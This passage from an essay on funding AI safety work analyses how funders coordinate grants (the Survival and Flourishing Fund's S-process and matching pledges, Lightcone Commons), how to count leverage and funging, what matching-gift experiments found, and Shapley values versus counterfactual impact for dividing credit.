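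Some of that support comes from Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs SFF's rounds. He said in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not facilitated some applications that evaluators recommended. Ashkie had no obvious reason to exaggerate these failures. The organisers can therefore stop a grant that the algorithm has produced, so an enthusiastic evaluator is not always enough to secure funding.

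SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It later said the panel had no power to approve or veto grants, and that earlier messages had wrongly suggested otherwise. At least three of the four panel members SFF has named (FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation) had been recommended for grants in the 2025 round. These organisations know the field well, but they may have had a stake in what happened to other applicants.

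On October 3, after announcing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it had learned of. He had already received a speculation grant. Paying early helps projects start sooner, but makes it harder for funders to change their minds.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka announced *Lightcone Commons* in July 2026. Funders can read every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money, and they can bring their own evaluators. Once everyone has approved their final grants, each funder has two months to pay. Any funder who doesn't pay loses access to all future rounds.

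The platform drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and evaluators can ignore subjects they don't understand. Neither funders nor evaluators can block someone else's grant, although the platform can refuse to handle the payment.

When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants our researcher to get up to $100,000, and a funder with $2 million wants her to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 five to one, so the larger funder pays about $83,000 and the smaller one about $17,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. A share as small as $17,000 is practical here because the funders can rely on the same evaluators.

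At launch, the tentative list of funders included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Two anonymous donors promised at least $3 million and $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund promised about $2 million each, and Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller added about $300,000 between them.

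Moskovitz was the only funder on that list whose withdrawal alone, if nobody had replaced him, would have made Tallinn's condition fail. The amounts from funders other than Tallinn added up to about $14.3 million with Moskovitz and $9.3 million without him. If the condition had failed, the field would not necessarily have lost Tallinn's $10 million, because he could have given it through SFF instead.

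By late October the condition hardly mattered, because the platform expected to grant about $45 million. If Tallinn gave $10 million of that, others were giving about $35 million. Manifund notes that the site no longer lists most funders' amounts, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the increase.

For projects that can't wait, funders can give selected people a budget for direct grants. If such a grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the grantor sees an 80 percent chance that the round will fund the project, the grant uses only $2,000 of the budget on average, so the same money can support about five times as many projects.

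The repayment rule also makes safe choices look cheap. A project that the round is sure to fund costs the grantor nothing, but paying early only gets it the money a few months sooner. An unusual project that the round will probably reject costs the grantor nearly the whole grant, although it may need the grantor most. Habryka wants funders to correct for this by giving larger budgets to grantors whose grants turn out well and by partly repaying grants for projects that the round almost funded.

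Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, or $60,000 on $3 million, and the platform charges another 3 percent. The evaluators' pay is reasonable for the work, but an evaluator who persuades a funder to keep the money for a later round may earn nothing for that advice.

By November 1 the platform had not published a list of grants or a final total, but the first round seemed to be over. That day Manifold, a prediction market company, said the platform's funders had decided to give Manifold $275,000. The second round was due to close in mid-December, and the organisers hoped to run a round every month after that.

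### Whether a shared round loses independent judgement

Separate funders waste money when they duplicate grants or wait for each other, but they may also catch each other's mistakes. With the hypothetical evaluators above, one approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 20 to 64 percent, and a second, independent approval raises it to 92 percent. If the second evaluator just follows the first one's notes, the chance stays at 64 percent.

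Shared rounds make that kind of copying easier. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can see each other's funding orders by default, and most have too little time to investigate every project themselves. Several work for more than one funder. Mowshowitz evaluates for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund and also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, is an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, to which both funds were contributing. He may therefore evaluate applicants he has already turned down.

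Sharing notes also helps a lot, because an evaluator who knows that an applicant faked data can warn everyone at once, whereas separate funders might each have to discover it. Unlike a committee that votes, the S-process lets an evaluator fund a project even if all the others disagree. The risk to independence comes mostly from evaluators talking before they have made up their own minds.

A shared round could keep much of its evaluators' independence by controlling when they see each other's views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators have initial and final versions of their curves, which the fund lets them publish. If enough evaluators published both versions, outsiders could measure how far discussion had moved them towards each other. Lightcone Commons could hide funding orders until every evaluator has submitted a first version, then open them all for debate.

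## Leverage: when a grant brings in other money

A grant has leverage when it causes another funder to spend money on the project that it would otherwise have spent elsewhere or kept. This is the opposite of funging, where a grant causes another funder to give the project less. A grant of $100,000 that attracts another $100,000 usually does less than twice as much good as it would alone, because the second $100,000 would have paid for something else.

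### Three ways to count the same money

In 2018 GiveWell illustrated the problem with a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The purchase causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would spend that $5,000 on something that saves 250 lives. GiveWell had used three methods over the years to calculate the cost per life saved in such cases.

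| Method | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life | When GiveWell used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's spending | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 | 2011 |
| Count half of the government's spending | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 | 2014 to 2016 |
| Count only the charity's spending, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 | 750 | about $6.67 | From late 2017 |

The second method halves the government's costs because its alternative would have saved half as many lives per dollar as the pills.

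GiveWell originally counted everyone's spending because that was simple and hard to manipulate. It switched to subtracting the lost lives because this best reflects what the charity causes to happen. If the government's alternative would also have saved 1,000 lives, the charity achieves nothing, because the same number of people survive and $5,000 is gone. Counting everyone's spending still gives $10 per life and adjusting the government's costs gives $15, while subtracting the lost lives correctly shows that the charity saved nobody.

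A charity that wanted to advertise its leverage could divide its own $5,000 by all 1,000 lives and claim a cost of $5 per life, but that figure leaves out the government's spending.

The choice of method matters for real charities too. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 percent of the costs of the deworming programmes that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative supported. GiveWell's new method made the charity look twice as cost-effective as counting all costs equally did. Treating the other 60 percent as free would have made it look 2.5 times as cost-effective. The difference implies that GiveWell valued what those governments and companies would otherwise have done at about a fifth of the programmes' benefits, assuming that the charity caused all their spending. GiveWell estimated that domestic government spending was about 75 percent as cost-effective as cash transfers, but described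 this estimate as very rough.

### The same sum for an AI safety grant

Suppose our fund gives $100,000 to a group that tests AI models, and the grant persuades another donor to give $100,000 as well. Each gift produces 100 units of value at the group. Without our grant, the other donor would have funded a different project, where the money would have produced 80 units. The group gains 200 units and the other project loses 80, so our grant adds 120 units, or 1.2 times what it would have achieved alone. Ignoring the other project's loss would put the multiple at 2.

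Let L be the number of dollars a grant brings in for each dollar of its own, and let r again be the value of the other funder's next-best use, as a fraction of the project's value. Then:

gain, as a multiple of the grant's own value = 1 + L(1 − r)

The loss from funging was p(1 − r), so the factor 1 − r scales both funging and leverage. A fund that dismisses funging because it trusts other funders to spend their money well can't consistently claim a large benefit from attracting that money.

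Leverage is most valuable when it brings in people who would not otherwise have given to anything useful. If the donor in the example would otherwise have bought a boat, r would be close to zero and the grant would be worth nearly twice its own value.

Leverage can also do harm. If the donor's other project was worth 125 units, our grant has moved the money to a worse use and the gain falls to 0.75. The same can happen if the group needs a second $100,000 less than the first. Say the second gift is worth only 60 units there, compared with 80 at the donor's other project. The total gain is then 80 units, and our fund would have done better to keep its grant private.

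### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges

Since 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has let applicants take part of their money as a matching pledge, a promise to give a stated amount for each dollar they raise from others, up to a limit. That year it recommended $34.33 million, of which $9.71 million (28 percent) was in pledges. Jaan Tallinn's conditional $10 million for Lightcone Commons applied a similar idea to a whole round.

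The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the applicant chooses a matching rate, a baseline amount it wants as an ordinary grant, a target for outside donations and a deadline. At a rate of 0.25x, SFF adds 25 cents to each dollar raised, and at 4x it adds four dollars.

SFF gives the example of a "Beta Institute" that asks for a baseline of $35,000 and a rate of 2x. It plans to raise $50,000, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. How the money is divided depends on how much the round recommends.

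| Total recommendation | Ordinary grant | Matching pledge | Outside money needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Applicants who accept this condition get more weight in the S-process, through a "leverage multiplier". The algorithm works in six steps:

1. It calculates how much each organisation would receive without any matching.
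2. It calculates the value of that money from the evaluators' marginal value functions.
3. It calculates the expected value again, adding the outside dollars that go with the pledge and allowing for the share of the pledge the organisation will probably claim.
4. It divides the result of step 3 by the result of step 2 to get the multiplier.
5. It multiplies each evaluator's curve for the organisation by that number.
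6. It calculates the grants again with the new curves.

Suppose the first pass gives the Beta Institute $100,000, every dollar is equally valuable, and SFF expects the Institute to claim the whole pledge. With the $32,500 from outside, it would have $132,500, so its multiplier is 1.325. An evaluator who valued the next dollar at 8 is then treated as valuing it at 10.6. If SFF expects the Institute to claim only 80 percent of the pledge, it would have $35,000 outright, $52,000 from the pledge and $26,000 from outside, for a total of $113,000, and the multiplier falls to 1.13. Diminishing returns also lower the multiplier. If the Institute claims the whole pledge but the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000, the multiplier is about 1.24.

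The applicant's choice of rate makes a much larger difference. The next table assumes that SFF recommends $100,000 entirely as a pledge, that the applicant claims all of it, and that every dollar is equally valuable.

| Rate | Outside money needed | Leverage multiplier | Actual gain if the pledge caused all the gifts and r is 0.8 | Actual gain if it caused none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 1 |
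| 1x | $100,000 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4x | $25,000 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1 |

SFF's published description does not mention subtracting anything for what the outside donors would otherwise have done with their money. By that description, the multiplier is calculated as if that money were free, as is the charity's figure of $5 per life.

SFF also doesn't require the pledge to have caused the gifts. A donation qualifies even if the donor promised it before SFF made the pledge, or gave it without knowing that a pledge existed. The money only has to arrive after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline. An organisation that receives $100,000 every year from a loyal donor could therefore ask for a 1x pledge, get a multiplier of 2 and claim the whole pledge without finding any new supporters. Applicants may exclude regular donors from the match, but that makes the pledge harder to claim. They also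 have a reason to ask donors who are ready to give in the summer to wait until SFF announces its results in the autumn.

A grantee may be able to claim a matching pledge in full even if the pledge brings in little new money. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $719,000 matching pledge for FAR.AI, which has announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders. If a small part of that money arrived within the matching period and FAR.AI hadn't excluded those funders from the match, it could have claimed the full pledge.

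The multiplier therefore overstates the programme's leverage. But leverage is only one of the programme's aims. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also wants to broaden the donor base of the groups it supports, make them more independent, and defer to other donors to some extent on how much a group should receive. The loose rules suit these aims better. If a foundation independently decides to give a group $200,000, its judgement is useful evidence whether or not it knew about the match. A stricter rule would also be hard to enforce, because a donor who wanted the group to get the extra money could say that the match had persuaded them.

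Deferring to other donors can put new and small groups at a disadvantage, though. A larger multiplier moves money within the round towards groups that can raise money elsewhere, while a new group with no supporters may need SFF's money more. A small group also has to raise enough to claim at least $10,000 in a quarter, which means $40,000 in donations at a rate of 0.25x.

### What happened when MIRI raised a match

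The largest pledge in 2025 went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SFF offered to match donations one for one up to $1.6 million, essentially everything it had recommended for MIRI that year. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individual donors gave $1,802,437, so MIRI received the full match.

A part-time SFF employee guessed that SFF would have given MIRI only somewhat less if it had not asked for a match, and said that any unclaimed money would have gone back to Tallinn. How much of the matching money MIRI received therefore depended on what donors gave. SFF's leverage was only the amount those donors gave beyond their usual donations.

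Even for the donors, it is hard to say how much matching money each one unlocked. They gave about $200,000 more than SFF would match, so anyone who gave less than that unlocked nothing, assuming everyone else's donations stayed the same. Hardly anyone could have known this at the time, because MIRI had received only $514,853 before December 25 and then received $582,427 on December 31 alone. A donor in mid-December who thought the fundraiser had an even chance of falling short could reasonably have expected each dollar to unlock 50 cents.

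About 195 of MIRI's roughly 350 donors were new, and they gave about $685,000, or 38 percent of the money. That fits SFF's aim of broadening the donor base, but this was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, and many of the new donors might have given without a match. Some returning donors, though, may have given more because of the match.

MIRI received two much larger gifts early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete its $6 million goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. It isn't clear that the pledge led to either gift. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in donations in January, which with the match left a gap of about $2.8 million, close to what the anonymous donor gave. If that donor was willing to fill whatever gap remained, a weaker fundraiser would have led to a larger gift, and part of the effect of the December donations was to save that donor money.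 The announcement gives no reason for Moskovitz's gift.

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 match

In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered the Long-Term Future Fund a donation match instead of another fixed grant, to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy's money. It offered $2 for every $1 that others donated over six months, up to $3.5 million, and made the same offer to a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. The match excluded any donor who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism and the reduction of catastrophic risks. Matching such donors could have left the funds more dependent on the field's existing large donors.

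With the match, a $1 gift gave the Fund $3, but Open Philanthropy said it would otherwise probably have spent its $2 on other grants in its longtermist portfolio. If those grants were as good as the Fund's, the match added nothing to the value of the gift. If they were half as good, the match made the gift worth 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times as much as it was alone. The match was worth most to donors who thought the Fund's grants were much better than Open Philanthropy's.

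The Long-Term Future Fund had used up its $3.5 million by December 21, more than a month before the deadline, so eligible donors had given at least $1.75 million. EA Funds, which ran both funds, had expected about $720,000 over the full six months, based on recent donations. Donations exceeded that forecast by roughly $1 million, or 29 cents for each dollar Open Philanthropy paid.

Even 29 cents probably overestimates what the match caused. The Fund published unusually detailed appeals during those months, and December is the best month for fundraising. Its sister fund, on identical terms, had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by the same date. That implies about $650,000 in donations, compared with a six-month forecast of $402,000. Donations rose at both funds, but something other than the match must explain much of the difference between them.

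This was a poor result if the aim was to attract money cheaply, but Open Philanthropy said its purpose was to give more influence to people outside the organisation who had evaluated the funds and liked them. It also said people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement. The offer served its stated purpose, because outside donors directed $3.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money to one fund and much less to the other.

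### Matches that nobody announces

Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and it has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches too.

If a grantee accepts at most a share c of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from other funders lets it accept up to c/(1 − c) dollars more from Good Ventures. That is $1 if the limit is one-half, 67 cents if it is 40 percent, and 50 cents if it is one-third.

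The match exists only while the limit keeps Good Ventures from giving as much as it wants to. Suppose a policy group has raised $1 million elsewhere and accepts at most half of its budget from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would like to give $1.5 million but can give only $1 million. Another $500,000 from an outside donor would let it give the remaining $500,000, but gifts beyond that would not bring in more from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures had wanted to give only $800,000, the outside donor's gift would have brought in no extra money, and Good Ventures might have responded by giving less.

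An outside dollar to the same group can therefore raise or lower the largest funder's grant. To find out which, the donor has to ask the group about its limit and ask Coefficient what Good Ventures would give without it. It also helps to know how firm the limit is, because a group that would relax its rule rather than lay off staff doesn't need the outside money to receive the rest.

Here too, the money a gift brings in could have been spent on something else. If the grant Good Ventures would otherwise make is 80 percent as good, a one-for-one implicit match raises the value of the donor's gift by a fifth. The match is worth more if Coefficient has too few staff to spend the money elsewhere soon.

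### Experiments on matching

The leverage multiplier depends on how much a match increases what other people give. Economists have tested this by sending different fundraising letters to randomly chosen groups.

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, wrote to 50,083 people on the mailing list of a liberal American civil liberties group who had given at least once since 1991, excluding those who had given more than $1,000. A third received an ordinary fundraising letter. The rest were also told that another member would match each dollar they gave with $1, $2 or $3. The last column of the table shows the increase in donations over the ordinary letter, divided by what the matching donor had to pay.

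| Offer for each $1 | Share who gave | Donations per letter | Matching donor's cost per letter | Extra donations per matching dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | none | none |
| $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $0.94 | 13 cents |
| $2 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $2.05 | 10 cents |
| $3 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $2.81 | 4 cents |

Taken together, the matching letters raised 19 percent more money per letter than the ordinary one and brought in 22 percent more donors. The more generous match rates had no additional effect, so they mostly cost the matching donor more. Donations per letter rose by 55 percent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but the match had little effect in the other states.

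At 13 cents of new donations per matching dollar, a one-for-one pledge has a multiplier of at most 1.13, even if the new donations cost nothing. SFF's method gives a multiplier of 2 because it also counts the money donors would have given anyway, about 87 percent of donations under the one-for-one offer. Such a pledge can still be worth making if the funder was going to support the group anyway, because the extra donations then cost the funder nothing.

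Some of that increase may not come from matching. People who read a letter offering a match also learn that a wealthy person thinks the cause deserves a large gift. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated these effects using a Bavarian State Opera appeal for a project for disadvantaged children. In June 2006, 14,000 opera-goers received one of four letters.

| What the letter mentioned | Average gift | Average amount the project received, with the match |
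|---|---|---|
| No large donor | €74.30 | €74.30 |
| A donor had given €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| The donor would add 50 cents to each euro, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| The donor would add a euro to each euro, up to €60,000 | €92.30 | €185 |

Between 3.5 and 4.2 percent of people gave, and this share did not differ significantly between the letter that announced the €60,000 gift and the letters that offered a match. Announcing the gift raised the average donation by more than three-quarters. Using the same money as a match made people give less than announcing it did. One explanation is that people cared how much the project received, and a match let them provide a given amount while giving less themselves.

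The matching letters still produced larger gifts than the letter that mentioned no large donor. Karlan and List could make only this comparison. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes should simply announce it. If the donor insists on a match, the charity is better off accepting than refusing.

This suggests that announcing a $1 million SFF grant might attract more money than offering the same amount as a match. The change would be easy, since SFF already announces its grants.

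Low matching rates may be a poor way to attract donors, although SFF's multiplier rewards them most. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) tested matches of $1 and 33 cents per dollar on nearly 20,000 previous donors and found only weak evidence that matching worked. Some versions did harm, such as a letter that combined a match below one-for-one with a high suggested gift of $75.

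A match may also bring forward gifts that people would have made later. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier in which students in Zurich who had received a match gave less in the long run than those who had not. A fundraiser that counts donations only until December 31 would miss the later drop.

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. Epperson and Reif (2017), in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, found that matches mostly raise the total without reducing people's own gifts. Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers and found that the total a charity receives rises strongly when giving becomes cheaper. But that total includes the matching money, so it can double even if donors give no more. Leverage depends on what donors themselves pay, which also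 rose on average under matching, though by much less and with wide variation between experiments. Clochard and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results are less likely to be published.

The effect of a match also seems to depend on who the donors are. According to *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary of Huck's work, a match raised total giving by 37 percent in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, apparently because poorer donors respond more to the price of giving.

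None of these letters went to a foundation with professional grantmakers. A foundation like that might ignore a match because it knows the matching money would have done good elsewhere, or respond strongly because it calculates exactly what its grant would unlock. SFF could learn more about its own donors by choosing at random, among applicants willing to accept either, who gets a pledge and who gets an announced grant. It made only 29 pledges in 2025, so it could detect only a large difference, but anyone who uses a multiplier of 2 is already assuming one that large.

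### Seed grants that larger funders follow

A small early grant can bring in far more money than a match if a large funder later takes over the project. For example, Coefficient Giving began supporting Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, when it was a research non-profit. Theorem has since become a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, according to Coefficient.

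Good seed funders look for projects that others will eventually want to fund, so many of their grantees would have found larger funders without them. Suppose a fund makes 20 seed grants of $50,000, or $1 million in total. Eight of the projects later receive $1 million each from a large foundation, and the fund reports that every dollar brought in eight more. But of 20 similar projects that the fund narrowly rejected, six also received $1 million. The seed grants therefore caused only about two of the eight large grants, or $2 for each seed dollar. If the foundation's alternatives were 80 percent as good, redirecting that $2 added value equal to 40 cents of the fund's own money. Each seed dollar then achieved 1.4 times its own value, compared with the 9 times implied by the fund's report.

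The best evidence that early grants can attract later money comes from applicants who narrowly missed funding. Early-career applicants just below a funding line later won only half as much grant money as those just above it, and selection can't easily explain the gap because the two groups were of almost equal quality at the start. But those below the line also applied for less, which suggests that a seed funder could create some leverage for free by encouraging the applicants it rejects to apply elsewhere.

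Without a comparison group, an evaluator can look at how the seed grant might have changed the larger funder's decision. The grant may have paid for a pilot whose results persuaded the larger funder, in which case the evaluator can check whether that funder cited the pilot. Or it may have kept a team together until the larger funder had time to look at it, in which case the evaluator can check whether that funder already knew the team. If the seed grant only served as an endorsement, recommending the team by phone might have had the same effect.

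AISTOF, a smaller funder than Coefficient Giving, supported technical safety research before Coefficient expanded its own programme in 2025. Coefficient attributes its change of mind to advances in AI and doesn't say that AISTOF's grantees influenced it. If that explanation is right, AISTOF deserves credit for starting some research earlier, but little or none for the money that followed.

GiveWell has a similar difficulty with new programmes that governments might later adopt. Its leverage estimates cover only the short term, so it considers later adoption separately, without quantifying it. In 2017 it gave No Lean Season, a new programme, more money than the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness alone would have justified, partly because a successful demonstration might attract money later.

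A seed funder could make such judgements easier to check by writing down, before each grant, how likely a larger funder is to support the project within two years if it gets the grant, and how likely if it doesn't. The seed funder could test the first estimate by following up the projects it funds, and test the second at least roughly by following up those it narrowly rejects. If it has more good applicants near its funding bar than it can fund, it could also choose among them by lottery, which would give it a fair comparison group with little downside.

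## Dividing credit among funders

A seed funder and the larger funder that follows it can both claim the same project, and both can be right. Suppose a project worth 100 units needs both their grants. If either funder had refused, the project would have achieved nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two claims add up to 200. Now suppose either grant would have been enough. If one funder had refused, the other's money would still have paid for everything, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Yet if both had refused, there would have been no project. (Both cases ignore freed money.)

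AI safety funders can easily double count credit for the same money. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, SFF matched $1.6 million of donations one for one. SFF could claim credit for the whole $3.2 million because its pledge attracted the donations, and the donors could claim credit for the same $3.2 million because they unlocked the pledge. The two claims would add up to $6.4 million, twice what SFF and the donors gave.

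### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each adds over every possible order of joining. When the project needs both grants, the first funder to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each funder comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 100)/2 = 50. When either grant would be enough, the first funder adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 50.

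Three parties can join a project in six orders. Suppose a seed funder pays for a pilot, a later funder pays for the full project, and a university hosts the work. Nothing can happen without the university. The university and the seed funder alone would produce a pilot worth 20 units. The university and the later funder alone would start late and produce 60 units. All three together would produce 100.

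| Order of joining | Seed funder adds | Later funder adds | Host adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, later, host | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Seed, host, later | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Later, seed, host | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Later, host, seed | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Host, seed, later | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Host, later, seed | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

The counterfactual impacts are 40 for the seed funder, 80 for the later funder and 100 for the host. They add up to 220, while the Shapley values add up to 100. The orders are used only for the calculation, so the fact that the seed funder paid first doesn't affect the Shapley values.

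### Shapley's gloves

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an evaluation of a player's prospects, made before the game begins. People only later used it to give credit for past good deeds.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates the Shapley value with a market for gloves. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a right glove and two traders have a left glove each, the Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. Under ordinary price competition, the left gloves would sell for nothing, because there is one too many.

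In a funding version of the glove example, a research group takes the place of the right glove and two funders take the place of the left gloves. Either funder could pay for the group's project in full. The group gets two-thirds of the credit and each funder gets a sixth. Each funder's counterfactual impact is zero, like the competitive price of a left glove. With seven such funders, the group's share rises to 87.5 percent and each funder's falls to 1.8 percent.

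Shapley also assumed that all players measure value on the same scale and can transfer it freely. Funders often can't meet the first condition. If SFF thinks a project is worth 100 units and Coefficient Giving thinks it is worth 30, they have to agree on a total before they can divide it.

### The case for maximising Shapley value

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that donors should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. The argument has roughly four steps:

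1. A measure of impact should divide the whole result among the people who contributed, without counting any of it twice.
2. Counterfactual impact doesn't do this. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.
3. The Shapley value is the only measure that does this while also meeting a few other reasonable conditions.
4. If every donor chooses the option with the highest Shapley value per dollar, the donors together do as much good as possible.

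The second step is correct for cases like these. The third is a mathematical result, which requires that equal contributors get equal shares, that someone who adds nothing gets nothing, and that shares in separate projects can be added together. The condition that someone who adds nothing gets nothing can't be derived from the others, although Sempere says it can. Splitting every total equally among everyone meets all the others but still rewards people who did nothing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* avoids the problem by including that condition in the rule that the shares must add up.

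The first step is reasonable for someone adding up the results of a whole field, but a donor choosing between two grants doesn't need it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending counterfactual impact, gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and both of those judges each made the difference between winning and losing, so all three can correctly claim the whole victory.

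Sempere supports the fourth step with an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, compared with 10 if they fund Q and R separately. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise counterfactual impact will choose P, although Q and R together produce 20 units. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for funding P and 10 for funding Q or R, so Shapley values favour Q and R.

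But Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. If Bob gives to P, the total is 15 if she joins him and 10 if she funds Q. If Bob funds R, the total is 20 if she funds Q and 10 if she gives to P, which would then be half-funded. She should choose P only if she thinks Bob is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Counterfactual reasoning can keep them both funding P, but only if each starts out expecting the other to fund it.

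The Shapley value has a similar problem. Suppose two funders could each pay the researcher's $150,000, and her project is worth 100 units. Each funder also knows of another $150,000 project, worth 40 units, that nobody else would fund. A second $150,000 for the researcher would achieve nothing.

| What the two funders do | Total value |
|---|---|
| Both pay the researcher | 100 |
| One pays her and the other funds its second project | 140 |
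| Both fund their second projects | 80 |

If each funder expects the other to pay her, each concludes that its own grant would have no counterfactual impact. Both then withdraw and fund other projects worth 40 units each, for a total of 80. Funders that maximise Shapley value both pay her, for a total of 100, because half the credit for her project is worth 50 units and full credit for another project is worth 40.

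It gives the same advice when one funder knows for certain that the other will pay. The second $150,000 then achieves nothing, and a project worth 40 units goes unfunded. So the fourth step is false, at least when funders calculate their shares one project at a time.

A defender of the Shapley value could correctly reply that the funders should consider everything they could do together. The best combination is worth 140, and each would get 70. But the funders would find this combination by comparing totals, and the Shapley value would only divide the result.

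Readers of Sempere's essay raised a related objection. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. If Alice simply compares her value of 7.5 from P with 10 from Q, she will fund Q, which produces 10 units instead of 15. Others answered that Alice has to treat Bob's payment as fixed when she calculates her value. She could have produced 10 alone and Bob nothing, so joining him creates a surplus of 5, which they split. Her value from P is then 12.5, so she correctly chooses P over Q.

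### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against a simpler way of sharing credit, the "share-of-the-total view", which divides a result equally among everyone who took part. In one of his cases, four people can save 100 lives if all of them join a rescue, but one of the four could instead save 50 other people alone. As Philosophy Now explains, an equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so on this view that person should save the 50, even though the 100 would then die.

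The Shapley value handles this case better because it accounts for what each person could do alone. The rescuer who has another option adds 50 lives when joining first, second or third, and 100 when joining last, for an average of 62.5. That is more than 50, so the rescuer stays. The other three get 12.5 each.

The Shapley value does worse with another of Parfit's examples. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. The cart is full when someone arrives with one more pint, which would only make it overflow. Parfit says this person has no moral reason to add it. A Shapley calculation that treated all 1,001 people alike would credit the latecomer with 99.9 percent of a pint. A donor to a project that already has all the money it can use is in the latecomer's position.

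Parfit's book also argued that people should sometimes consider what they do together, not just the effects of their own acts. He later withdrew this claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing that the mistake had been his and that the effects of single acts were enough. He argued that what you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do.

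The case of Alice and Bob fits this distinction closely. If both have given to P, neither could have done better by changing only their own donation, so each acted rightly, but together they could have produced 20 units instead of 15. Parfit thought both statements could be true, and that people should still base their decisions on their best predictions of what others will do.

The 2026 essay argues, less cautiously, that apparent problems with counterfactual impact disappear once everyone works out what the others would do. In its example, four rescuers can save 100 people together or 50 each alone. If one person's refusal to join would lead the other three to leave, refusing saves 200 people. But if the others will join whatever happens, each rescuer does best by joining, and only 100 people survive, 100 fewer than if all four had worked alone. (The essay gives 200 and 100 as the numbers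 saved with and without the last rescuer, but its own assumptions give 100 and 50.)

Philosophers also disagree about whether taking part can matter in itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes Eggleston's objection that Parfit's book committed Parfit to saying it can, and that this contradicted Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. Parfit's later draft avoids the contradiction by giving up the appeal to groups.

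### What to fund now

A funder choosing its next grant should use counterfactual impact, including freed money and leverage. In the example above, suppose one funder is certain that the other would pay the researcher. It should still pay her itself if the other funder would spend the freed $150,000 on something worth more than 40 units. The Shapley comparison of 50 with 40 leaves out where the freed money goes, so it can't show this.

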